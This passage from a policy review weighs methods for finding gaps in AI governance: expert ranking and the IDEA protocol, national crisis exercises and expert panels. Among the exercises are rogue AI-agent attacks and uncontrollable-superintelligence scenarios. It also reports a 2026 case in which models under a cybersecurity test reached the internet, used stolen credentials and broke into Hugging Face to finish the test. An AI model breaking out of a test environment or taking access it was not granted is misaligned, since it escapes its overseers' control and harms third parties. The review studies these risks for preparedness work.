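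Suppose that only three issues go forward to the discussion. The orphaned agents issue drops out, although E, the panel's only insolvency lawyer, gave it almost full marks. It would also drop out if the panel used means, since its mean score is 428, against 520 for used chips, and its mean rank is 3.4, against 3.0. With the median, E's opinion makes no difference, because the median rank would still be 4 if E had ranked the issue last like everyone else.

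Sutherland and Ockendon adopted medians to reduce bias, since a single enthusiast cannot then push a pet issue up the list. But medians don't distinguish an enthusiast from a specialist, so a panel needs another way to tell them apart.

Low agreement is a warning sign. Wintle and colleagues suggest measuring agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the panellists' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The organisers add up the ranks for each issue (here 7, 11, 15 and 17), take each total's distance from their average of 12.5, square the distances and add them. The result is 59. It would have been 125 if all five panellists had agreed completely, so W is 59/125, or 0.47. Without panellist E, W would be 0.83. The organisers can see from this gap that the median ranks hide a serious disagreement, but not who is right.

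The other protection is the right to rescue an issue. E uses it, two other panellists look into orphaned agents before the workshop, and they report that no authority has a duty to switch such agents off. After the discussion, everyone scores all four issues again. These are the new ranks:

| Issue | A | B | C | D | E | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphaned agents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
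| Insurance | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Used chips | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A final list of two would now contain orphaned agents and insurance, but not shared model, which was second before the discussion. W has risen to 0.66, but higher agreement does not prove that the new order is better, since E may just be a persuasive speaker. Private rescoring removes the pressure to please E but not the effect of a good speech, so it matters that other people had checked the facts beforehand.

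### The IDEA protocol

A list of issues doesn't give officials numerical estimates. To estimate how many companies will close next year with AI agents still running, for example, they need a different procedure. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes one that resembles the conservation scan. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers developed the protocol after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions.

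The experts first investigate the question on their own, and the organisers hold back background figures until later so that nobody anchors on them. Each expert then privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies within their range. The best guess comes after the extremes because people who start with it tend to stay too close to it, while thinking about the extremes first makes them consider how they could be wrong. When the question is about the probability of a single event, the organisers leave out the percentage, because few people can say how sure they are of their own probability estimates.

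A range from someone who is 60 per cent sure is not comparable with one from someone who is 90 per cent sure, so the organisers stretch or shrink them all to the same level, usually 80 or 90 per cent. Write B for the best guess, L and U for the lowest and highest values, C for the expert's confidence and S for the common level. The new limits are:

- lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C
- upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

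Suppose an expert guesses 20 companies, with a range of 10 to 40, and is 60 per cent sure of that range. At a common level of 80 per cent, S/C is 80/60, or about 1.33, and the range widens to about 7 to 47. This assumes that ranges widen in proportion to confidence, which is only a convenient approximation. The experts can correct the result if it doesn't fit their views.

Next, the experts see everyone's estimates on a graph, under code names, and discuss why the estimates differ. Hemming and colleagues stress that the aim is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and that the experts need not agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate. The organisers usually average the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately, giving every expert the same weight.

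The guide illustrates the purpose of the discussion with a group that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or less, but the remaining expert's guess was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. This is the reverse of the orphaned agents problem, because averaging gave one expert far too much influence. Using the median would have prevented this from the start, but it would also have discounted the outlying estimate if it had been right. Hemming and colleagues advise against deleting such outliers unless they are plainly impossible, and want the facilitator to ask for the reasons behind them.

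They also concede that the simple averaging in their final step is less accurate than some alternatives. Two large comparisons, based on dozens of earlier studies, found that it performs poorly next to methods that fit a full probability distribution to each expert's answers. They keep it because participants understand it and can do it in a spreadsheet. For similar practical reasons, they recommend 10 to 20 experts, although groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12, and allow the whole exercise to take place by email. Preparation can take up to four months, and the exercise itself, with up to 30 questions, takes two to six weeks.

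*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a case study in which pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones. But IDEA needs questions with a factual answer, so it could help a government estimate how often developers will miss a reporting deadline, but not judge whether the deadline is fair.

### When the disagreement is the result

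For questions like that one, organisers can use a policy Delphi, which is meant to produce the strongest opposing views on an issue so that policymakers can weigh them (Hsu and Sandford, *The Delphi Technique*). Murray Turoff devoted a chapter to the method in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method Techniques and Applications* (1975).

In the invented panel, the organisers of a policy Delphi would have kept the issue of orphaned agents past the first round. They would have asked E for the best case that governments need a new rule, asked the other four for the best case that existing insolvency law is enough, and circulated both for criticism. The final report would give the two positions and the facts on which they depend. This method suits governance gaps well because people often disagree about whether a missing rule is a gap at all. However, the report is of little use to a minister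 with only a few minutes to read it, since it does not reduce 88 issues to fifteen.

### What AI now does, and what the panel still does

Software was collecting signals long before chatbots existed. Wintle and colleagues describe the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which has guided Australian policy since 2006. It gathers news, research and social media posts that contain words such as "outbreak" or "dead", and registered users promote the important ones and mark the junk. The system once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

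Automated searches like these have three limits. They cannot find an event before someone posts about it, they cannot reach material behind paywalls or on private networks, and they depend on keywords, which are hard to choose when nobody yet knows what to look for. Language models ease the keyword problem because they can group texts by meaning, but they don't help with the other two. Those two are serious for AI governance because much of the earliest evidence of a new risk is held by the companies that build AI models.

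*AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that two-thirds of the 167 foresight experts surveyed across 55 countries in mid-2025 already used AI. Among these users, 69 per cent used it to analyse or group trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent for horizon scanning. Most used it as a research assistant to gather and summarise information, which made the work only about 10 to 15 per cent faster, according to the survey. A few had built AI into the whole process, with agents that collect and sort signals continuously.

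The respondents came from the networks of the two organisations and the Dubai Future Foundation, so they are probably keener on new methods than the average official. The figures are more than a year old, and use has presumably grown since then, though the differences between groups may persist. In the private sector, 93 per cent said they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 53 per cent in the public sector, where rules on confidential data also restrict what staff may enter into a chatbot.

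When the survey asked about drawbacks, respondents most often mentioned unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output. Some also worried that models trained mostly on English-language and Western material would miss signals from elsewhere. Because the models draw on existing knowledge, they reportedly struggle with the unlikely and unfamiliar developments that a scanning panel is looking for. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. In April 2024, the researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot for types of weak signal that might warn of a disease outbreak, and it listed standard ones such as fever cases and bird deaths. When they asked what might predict the disease's spread beyond the first outbreak, it gave practically the same answer. Current models are much stronger, so the example is more useful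 for deciding what to test than for judging what AI can't do.

A panel can divide the work between AI and experts, as a European exercise on biodiversity research did. *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) reports that AI-assisted analysis of 87 key sources found more than 8,000 research gaps, which an expert panel reduced to 127 questions. The panel kept fewer than 2 in 100, far below the usual 10 to 30 in 100, because AI had made candidates easy to produce and left the experts with many more to reject. At that scale, it is impractical for every panellist to read and score every item, as the 26 conservation experts do, so the software's first grouping of the material strongly influences what the experts see.

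Participants may also use AI without the organisers asking them to. While preparing the 2026 workshop, Sutherland and colleagues discovered that participants had used generative AI to write two of the submissions. They kept both but examined them more strictly than the rest, and neither reached the final fifteen. Two cases are too few to judge the quality of AI's ideas, particularly as the reviewers knew which submissions were written with AI.

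Miles and colleagues think AI has least to offer at the beginning, when an organisation decides what to scan for and whose interests count. A chatbot can summarise how other agencies have done this, but the choice involves values, and the people who make it also learn from arguing about it. A panel that used AI to collect its long list would still need panellists to contribute unpublished things they have heard at work and to explain to a sceptical official why they ranked an issue first.

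## Which gaps have crisis exercises found?

The senior officials who played through the FlowGPT crisis in Germany, the Netherlands and France wanted, among other things, an agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, their own means of assessing an AI model, better information from its developer, and international arrangements that can start quickly. American and Canadian groups that faced quite different crises asked for several of the same things. This overlap is weaker evidence that the gaps are real than it first appears, because several of the organisers used the same method and had often built the missing item into the scenario before play began.

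### Criminal misuse of a state-backed model

RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed the three European exercises together, drawing on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. According to Shamir and colleagues, the players first had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Criminals were using FlowGPT at scale, but cyberattacks happen every day, and nobody had agreed how many attacks, or how fast, would require the Cabinet's attention. The players therefore spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

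The organisers had also given the government a conflict of interest. In the scenario, the state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage. The ministers had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's voluntary risk assessment, although the developer had good reasons to play the risk down.

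In the first turn, the government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close accounts, tighten safeguards and hand over records of misuse, and a government that funds the developer can insist on this. In the second turn, criminals who lost access to FlowGPT could switch to the open-weight competitor and run it on their own machines, beyond any company's control. The attacks could therefore have continued even if FlowGPT's developer had done everything the ministers asked.

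The players wanted developers to share information regularly, with public funding and procurement as leverage. After this change, that arrangement is of little use, because a developer can't monitor criminals who run its model themselves. Independent technical capacity is useful in both turns, and perhaps more so in the second, since officials can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone.

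Two other priorities hardly depend on the AI model involved. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how easily attackers using AI could damage essential infrastructure or government systems, so they could not decide what to protect first. Players also found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than issuing a broad warning or saying nothing.

In all three sessions, players discussed whether to share intelligence about threats only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They wanted international frameworks that governments could activate quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

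### An attack from an unknown source

The players of RAND's Robot Insurgency did not know whom to blame for the cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They considered several suspects, each of which called for a different foreign policy:

- China. The players would treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- Terrorists. The United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
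- A rogue AI agent. The United States would need rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent spread.

Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government can hardly mobilise against China in the South China Sea while asking it for deep cooperation on network security. Uncertainty about further attacks also made players reluctant to wait for better evidence and pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. In every run, several players suggested investing in faster attribution, which means establishing who or what carried out an attack.

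They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was guilty: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The second turn, in which players learn that AI agents acted on their own, exposed a longer list of gaps. Players in every run wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They wanted a team that could quickly analyse an AI model, but were unsure whether the government could staff it, since most of the expertise is in private companies. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a channel to Beijing that both sides had set up before the emergency.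 In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed for all this coordination.

Some plans were missing because nobody had settled the underlying question. In the two runs that discussed public messaging, some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. The government can't write a useful public announcement until it has chosen between these positions. Players also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that is not a state, a group or a person. When they asked which infrastructure to unplug first, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was too general for the purpose.

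The table shows who took part.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The third run had no current or former principals, the senior officials who would sit on such a committee, and the fourth had no analysts. Attribution, targeted shutdown and the channel to Beijing came up in all four runs, so analysts' preoccupations cannot fully explain why these issues arose. Points that came up in only one or two runs are less certain, because Smith and colleagues do not say which kind of group raised them.

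The idea of targeted shutdown came partly from RAND's scenario, in which the US government was already considering whether to shut down digital systems. The players added the doubt that anyone could do this selectively, and pointed out that some of the companies whose help would be needed are abroad.

A real event in July 2026 resembled the second turn on a much smaller scale. According to *Red Kraken*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had found a way onto the internet, combined stolen credentials with unknown vulnerabilities, and broken into Hugging Face, a popular online community for AI developers, to complete the test. OpenAI revealed the cause itself, but if a developer stayed silent or did not notice, investigators would need the analytical team that RAND's players wanted.

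### Claims that officials could not check

RAND has also run a scenario without an attack, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

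The players had to judge whether twelve months was realistic and whether the company had built what it claimed. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI well enough to make such judgments, both at home and abroad, and to have a framework for dealing with AI companies. There was no agreed definition of AGI, and a player's definition influenced how much time they thought the government had. Players who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage recommended responses so aggressive that officials would have had to bypass normal procedures.

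Players agreed much less about what the government should do next. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Better technical knowledge would have helped both camps but would not have settled the argument, which was partly about values.

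*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise about a pandemic that began when somebody accidentally released a virus generated with AI. In the scenario, several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants, who debated, among other things, whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them.

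The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which countries also need for natural outbreaks. The most urgent remedy for an AI risk may therefore lie outside AI policy. But participants in the violet teaming pilot pointed out that such a system is itself a target. A government that builds one therefore also has to protect it.

### Attacks on infrastructure and emergency services

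The crises in RAND's exercises follow a script, whatever the players decide. By contrast, at a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, NATO teams faced Ukrainian specialists who were trying to beat them. The NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre hosted the exercise. The best account is *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. The Ukrainians played a fictional country, Karti, that caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure in neighbouring Perantsa. They also ran AI-generated social media campaigns, with messages such as "Perantsa can't help, but Karti does."

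The NATO teams won narrowly, by defending critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who directs the German armed forces' Centre for Digitalization, found the Ukrainians more creative, more skilled with AI and faster. She also observed that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other" and do not always align what they tell the public. Some participants joined remotely from their home countries, and the teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, as they probably would in a real crisis.

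Ministries that fail to coordinate would have the same trouble in an ordinary flood, although FDD emphasizes AI. Poor coordination is more harmful when an attacker can use AI to spread convincing messages in the hours before the ministries agree on a statement.

CSIS also used an active opponent. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees defended the United States in a simulated Taiwan crisis set in summer 2027. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five were AI-related, such as logistics planning software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

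Red Kraken first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. When the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs, it attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers, carriers and government customers. Finally, it attacked undefended AI-enabled software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, corrupting the information people use to make decisions. CSIS wants the US cybersecurity agency and the Department of War to map the commercial software, cloud providers and AI systems that military mobilisation depends on.

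The rules explain much of the result. If the attacker has ten tokens and can see where the defender has put its own, the defender needs at least eight tokens on each of the ten targets, or eighty in all, to be safe everywhere. With fewer, some target is always open, and a competent attacker will find it. The lawmakers' choices may show which targets politicians tend to overlook, but they come from one group in one session. CSIS also has an interest in the conclusion, because its first recommendation to Congress is to encourage and fund more games with AI agents like the one it had just demonstrated.

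An earlier exercise dealt with the local services that would receive the emergency calls. On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group, brought together public safety leaders, federal officials and AI experts at an emergency operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia. They discussed how AI tools could delay a response, shut systems down for long periods or undermine trust in first responders. The exercise focused on threats that the organisers expected within six to twelve months.

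The group announced no specific gaps. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that the threat from AI was outpacing preparedness, which the group also argues in its advocacy. The event shows that such exercises can reach local services, but it adds very little to what is known about those services' weaknesses.

### From stalled AI to superintelligence

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and Cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About thirty people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed five scenarios for 2030, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

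In the mildest scenario, AI stops improving but spreads through the economy. In another, it comes close to human ability in many fields. The other three involve superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability): two or more controllable systems that compete, a single controllable system, and one or more systems that nobody can control.

Participants worried even about a scenario in which AI progress stalled, because they expected adoption alone to transform national security. They wanted better coordination between departments, more information exchange between the security services and companies, and international cooperation on evaluating AI. In the closing session, they proposed a dedicated government office for AI and suggested treating some AI labs as critical infrastructure so that the labs could share information relevant to national security. They also called for international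 monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed measures and a planned response when a system crosses a threshold. Participants widely supported incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers.

Participants considered a single controllable superintelligence, once under American control and once under Chinese control. In the American case, they saw possible benefits as well as dangers such as a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they recommended emergency plans and new international bodies. In the Chinese case, nobody named a benefit, one participant said it would be "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and they mostly recommended diplomatic pressure through alliances. Since the technology was the same, the difference presumably comes from views about the two countries, or from who took part.

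Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort possible policies into no-regret measures, such as incident monitoring, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly if one particular future arrives. One such bet is an international agreement that could enforce a moratorium on superintelligence. They argue that governments may have to start both at once, rather than only preparing the bets as a cautious government normally would, because AI could advance too suddenly to put the bets into effect later. This argument depends on how likely one thinks the extreme scenarios are, a question the workshop deliberately set aside.

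Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each, more than twice as long as a RAND exercise. The paper's lessons come from the three lead facilitators, whose views an independent specialist collected in a structured procedure.

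The facilitators recall that governments usually made policy slowly and in reaction to events, while states and the public were still catching up with the effects of the previous generation of AI. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of model parameters or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other and deception was common. These governments therefore lacked both information about companies and a way to verify agreements.

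These findings are the recollections of people who ran the game, and one of its two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The game also starts from race-like conditions, so the repeated races are not surprising. When players acting as a company neglect safety, their choices are evidence of how they think companies behave. But many different players had a chance to reach a good outcome over 43 games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that doing so almost always required cooperation between competitors.

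### The findings by kind of gap

The table sorts the main findings by what the players lacked. Some could go in more than one row.

| Kind of gap | What players lacked | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Rules of engagement for an AI agent that nobody controls; adaptable legislation on AI | Robot Insurgency, Canada |
| No legal power | Possibly, authority to have particular machines switched off | Robot Insurgency |
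| No technical capacity | People and tools to assess an AI model without relying on its developer | Europe, Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots |
| No information | Developers' knowledge of their own models; an overview of vulnerable infrastructure and software | Europe, Robot Insurgency, Canada, CSIS |
| No agreed owner | Someone to coordinate ministries, or to deal with AI companies | NATO, Canada, Two Moonshots |
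| No trigger | A threshold at which an AI problem becomes a national crisis or calls for a set response | Europe, Canada |

The row on legal powers contains surprisingly little. Smith and colleagues report that players doubted the government's ability to shut machines down, but RAND's category of "capabilities" is so broad that it can easily hide a missing statute. Players who act as Cabinet members may also assume that a lawyer will find the authority they need. In the violet teaming pilot, by contrast, policy experts noticed a missing legal power in a session of about an hour, probably because they were examining a specific proposal for a specific agency.

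Players in Europe, Canada and all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted more international cooperation, but this gap is hard to place in the table because what is missing depends on the crisis. Players may lack a treaty, a telephone line or a partner they trust. A government can set up a telephone line fairly cheaply, but it cannot create a treaty or trust alone.

### Do the organisers confirm each other's findings?

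RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the institute has run hundreds of these simulations, and Girven has announced an eventual synthesis across scenarios, which include one called Cyber Surprise. Counting runs would exaggerate the evidence, because repeating a scenario shows whether different players react to it in the same way, but not whether it is a good guide to real crises.

RAND's exercises also share a format, a set of questions and some of their staff. Gregory Smith, for example, co-wrote the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift. RAND Europe and its partners used the same Day After format for FlowGPT. Agreement among these four scenarios is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated studies.

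Much of the agreement between the exercises comes from their scenarios. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers hid the attacker, and the players asked for attribution. The players of Two Moonshots received two claims they could not check, and wanted a way to check them. FlowGPT's organisers gave the Cabinet no trustworthy assessment of the model, and the Cabinet wanted one. In all three, a leading request was for something the organisers had withheld. The players may still be right, but the exercises show only that these things would be useful in such a crisis. Finding out whether real governments lack them requires separate research.

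Written material can also shape what players mention, because people who have just read about a danger are more likely to raise it. CIGI sent participants a background paper on the scenarios before the Ottawa workshop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 at which the organisers presented their own research before the scenarios began.

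The evidence for a gap is stronger when players raise it in a scenario about something else. By this standard, dependence on private companies is well supported. The threat in Robot Insurgency is an AI agent, yet players in every run noted that the government would need the companies that build and operate the machines. The Canadian participants raised information exchange with companies even for a future in which AI had stopped improving. In the CSIS game, the lawmakers protected the transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. The three exercises had different organisers and used different methods.

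Evidence from outside the exercises also suggests that triggers are missing. European and Canadian participants both asked for thresholds, and Schwab and colleagues, who mapped the law without using scenarios, found that prohibitions on AI lack them too. They also found that nobody is responsible for combining reports about several companies' models. This is consistent with the complaints about coordination, though a legal survey cannot show whether ministries talk to each other.

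Whether a government lacks technical capacity depends on the country. The UK's AI Security Institute would give a British Cabinet some of the expertise that the fictional ministers lacked. The institute also helped to develop the European exercises, in which players concluded that governments need independent technical capacity. That is a reason to look for the same finding elsewhere. Two Moonshots, which RAND ran in the United States, offers only partial support because it used the same format.

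*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* uses raters instead of asking players what they wish they had. The raters judge how many scenarios call for a given government capability, and whether a government could use it in the time the crisis allows. In the preliminary results, joint international action and the ability to mobilise institutions rank near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. This agrees with what the European and NATO players found difficult. But the results cover only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each.

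## Which gaps have expert panels found?

Expert panels on AI have mostly pointed to slow problems that no single emergency would reveal. They found that regulators lack the resources to enforce the law, a few companies control much of the technology, and few rules hold developers responsible for harm to the public. The panels have been less successful at finding gaps that nobody had noticed, partly because most ranked a list that the organisers had largely drawn up in advance.

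### Discovering new gaps or ranking known ones

If organisers give experts a list of 24 risks, the experts can say which ones worry them most. A risk missing from the list won't appear in the results unless panel members can add it, even if half of them know about it.

Four panels on AI differed in how much they let their members raise issues of their own. SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, began by asking experts to name the most important issues and then had them rate the answers (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*). The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures rated a list that combined research by OECD staff with members' own suggestions (OECD, 2024). Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance, in which experts mostly rated statements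 written by the researchers but could also comment and answer some open questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate risks from an existing catalogue.

| Panel | Period | Experts | Source of the list | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | 2019–2020 | 41, 26 and 43 in three rounds | Experts' open answers, plus the project's own research | Discovery, then ranking |
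| OECD expert group | From 2023 | More than 65 by mid-2024 | OECD research and members' suggestions | Some discovery, mostly ranking |
| European policy Delphi | 2024 | 29 | The researchers, after an expert roundtable | Mostly ranking |
| Delphi on 24 risks | 2025 | 272 | A published catalogue of AI risks | Ranking |

None of the four studies asked experts to score novelty, as the conservation scans do, so issues didn't score lower for being well known. Three of them also mostly covered risks, and a severe risk is not necessarily a governance gap, because good rules for it may already exist. So a ranking of risks suggests where to look for gaps but doesn't show that any exist.

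### What experts raised themselves

Open questions do not always lead experts to new issues. In SHERPA's first round, the experts most often named a lack of transparency (19 mentions), loss of privacy (17), bias and discrimination (17), and loss of human decision-making (12). Stahl and colleagues concede that the answers closely matched the existing literature and contained few surprises. The wording of the question probably contributed to this, since people asked for the three most important issues tend to choose familiar ones. Asking for an issue that others have missed would require them to look further.

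Some members of the OECD group also thought that people favour what they already know, and that this might explain why AI safety did well in their survey and why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits.

The group's discussions produced more specific ideas than its survey. At a meeting in June 2024, some members pointed out that AI regulations and voluntary commitments mostly apply to the companies that develop models and largely leave out those that supply the computing power. One member compared these suppliers to banks, which can suspend an account when a card payment looks fraudulent. A computing provider could perhaps intervene in a similar way when it sees signs of dangerous AI development. The OECD's summary presents this as a question for further work. To try it, a government would have to decide what counts as a warning sign and who may order a suspension.

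In November 2024, the group also considered a project to classify AI agents, which carry out tasks with increasing independence, by their characteristics. Participants noted that plugins, which connect a language model to other software, may fall outside some definitions of an agent but still let the model affect the outside world (OECD, 2025). A law that placed duties only on "agents" could therefore miss systems that do much the same things. One participant suggested updating the OECD's existing classification of AI systems instead of creating a new one.

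A few people made these remarks, and the group did not vote on them, so they are useful leads that a later panel would have to test. The two most recent Delphis partly tested the idea about computing providers, with mixed results. Ojanen and colleagues asked whether the EU should proactively regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips behind AI rather than only its uses. About 58 per cent of the experts agreed, just short of the 60 per cent the researchers required for even a low level of consensus. The experts in the 24-risk Delphi gave infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility for addressing AI risks. However, that study put suppliers of computing power and suppliers of data in one category, although the experts treated the two differently in their comments.

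### Important, or merely easy to act on?

The OECD group's survey in August 2023 covered 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. Members rated each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability. Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, given its likely effects and their probability. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will.

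The organisers used two scales so that they could distinguish important problems that governments can readily address from those that would need unusual effort. Members warned that readers could easily mistake low actionability for low priority. The organisers also calculated how far members disagreed about each item, since an item can get a middling average either because most members gave it middling scores or because they were sharply divided.

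By mid-2024, the list had changed slightly, to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The group then selected ten of each and, unlike the other panels, compared its priorities with current policy to see where governments had begun to act and where gaps might remain. This is the right way to turn a list of risks into a list of gaps, because a ranking by importance does not show which rules exist.

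The OECD published the results in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). One of the ten priority risks, according to the OECD summary *AI's potential futures*, is that governments will fail to keep up with the technology, leaving companies and the public unsure who is responsible or liable for harm. The ten recommended policies include clearer liability rules, bans on the most harmful uses, compulsory disclosure of how developers built and tested their models, and measures against excessive concentration of power. The summary also says that policymakers should think more about a future in which AI displaces enough labour to fundamentally change wages and employment, and that governments should invest more in their ability to look ahead.

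Most of these recommendations are too broad for an official to draft from. "Clear rules on liability" could mean a new duty for developers, a new right for victims, or a change in who has to prove what in court. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues is more useful because it records which specific provisions are present or absent. But the OECD list includes matters that such a mapping would hardly show, like whether a government is preparing for mass unemployment.

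### Better enforcement in Europe

Ojanen and colleagues asked about governance more directly than any other panel did. Of the 203 people they invited, 29 took part, giving 22 responses in the first round (April and May 2024) and 19 in the second (May and June). Almost all were academics, policymakers, or people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Only two people from industry answered in the first round and one in the second.

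The study differed from a normal Delphi in some ways. The experts saw only general findings from the first round, they didn't answer the same questions again, and seven of the nineteen people in the second round were new. The results are therefore more like those of two linked surveys than a set of opinions that people revised after reading each other's arguments. Ojanen and colleagues defend these choices by arguing that a policy Delphi should collect a wide range of views.

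When the experts ranked seven emerging issues, the physical infrastructure of AI, such as chips, data centres, energy and water, came first, with an average rank of 3.38. The concentration of power in a few companies (3.52) and the need for global governance (3.57) were so close behind that the order of the three means little. The danger that regulation would stifle innovation came last, at 5.10, which is unsurprising in a panel with so few people from industry.

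The experts also chose up to three gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten. Twelve of the 22 chose the power of the largest American AI companies and the risk that industry would capture its regulators. The lack of ways for citizens to take part, the absence of global bodies, and too little investment in public digital infrastructure each received ten votes. Only two experts chose unclear liability between the providers and users of general-purpose AI, although liability is prominent in the OECD's recommendations.

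In the second round, the panel rated six ways to keep the AI Act effective as the technology changes. Sufficient resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84 per cent of the experts considering them somewhat or very important. These resources would go to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the Act. Updating the law through secondary legislation ranked second. The EU favours defining AI without reference to particular techniques and using regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment before they have to comply in full, but the experts rated both lower and ranked sandboxes last.

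Some experts thought the AI Office also needed a mandate to scan the horizon and monitor new uses. Several criticised weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, and one said authorities must be able to give advice as well as enforce rules. Weak enforcement fits the category of missing technical capacity, because the people who should apply the law may be too few or lack the skills. Ojanen and colleagues connect the problem with the EU's recent moves to simplify its digital laws, which they fear could take enforcement tools away from authorities.

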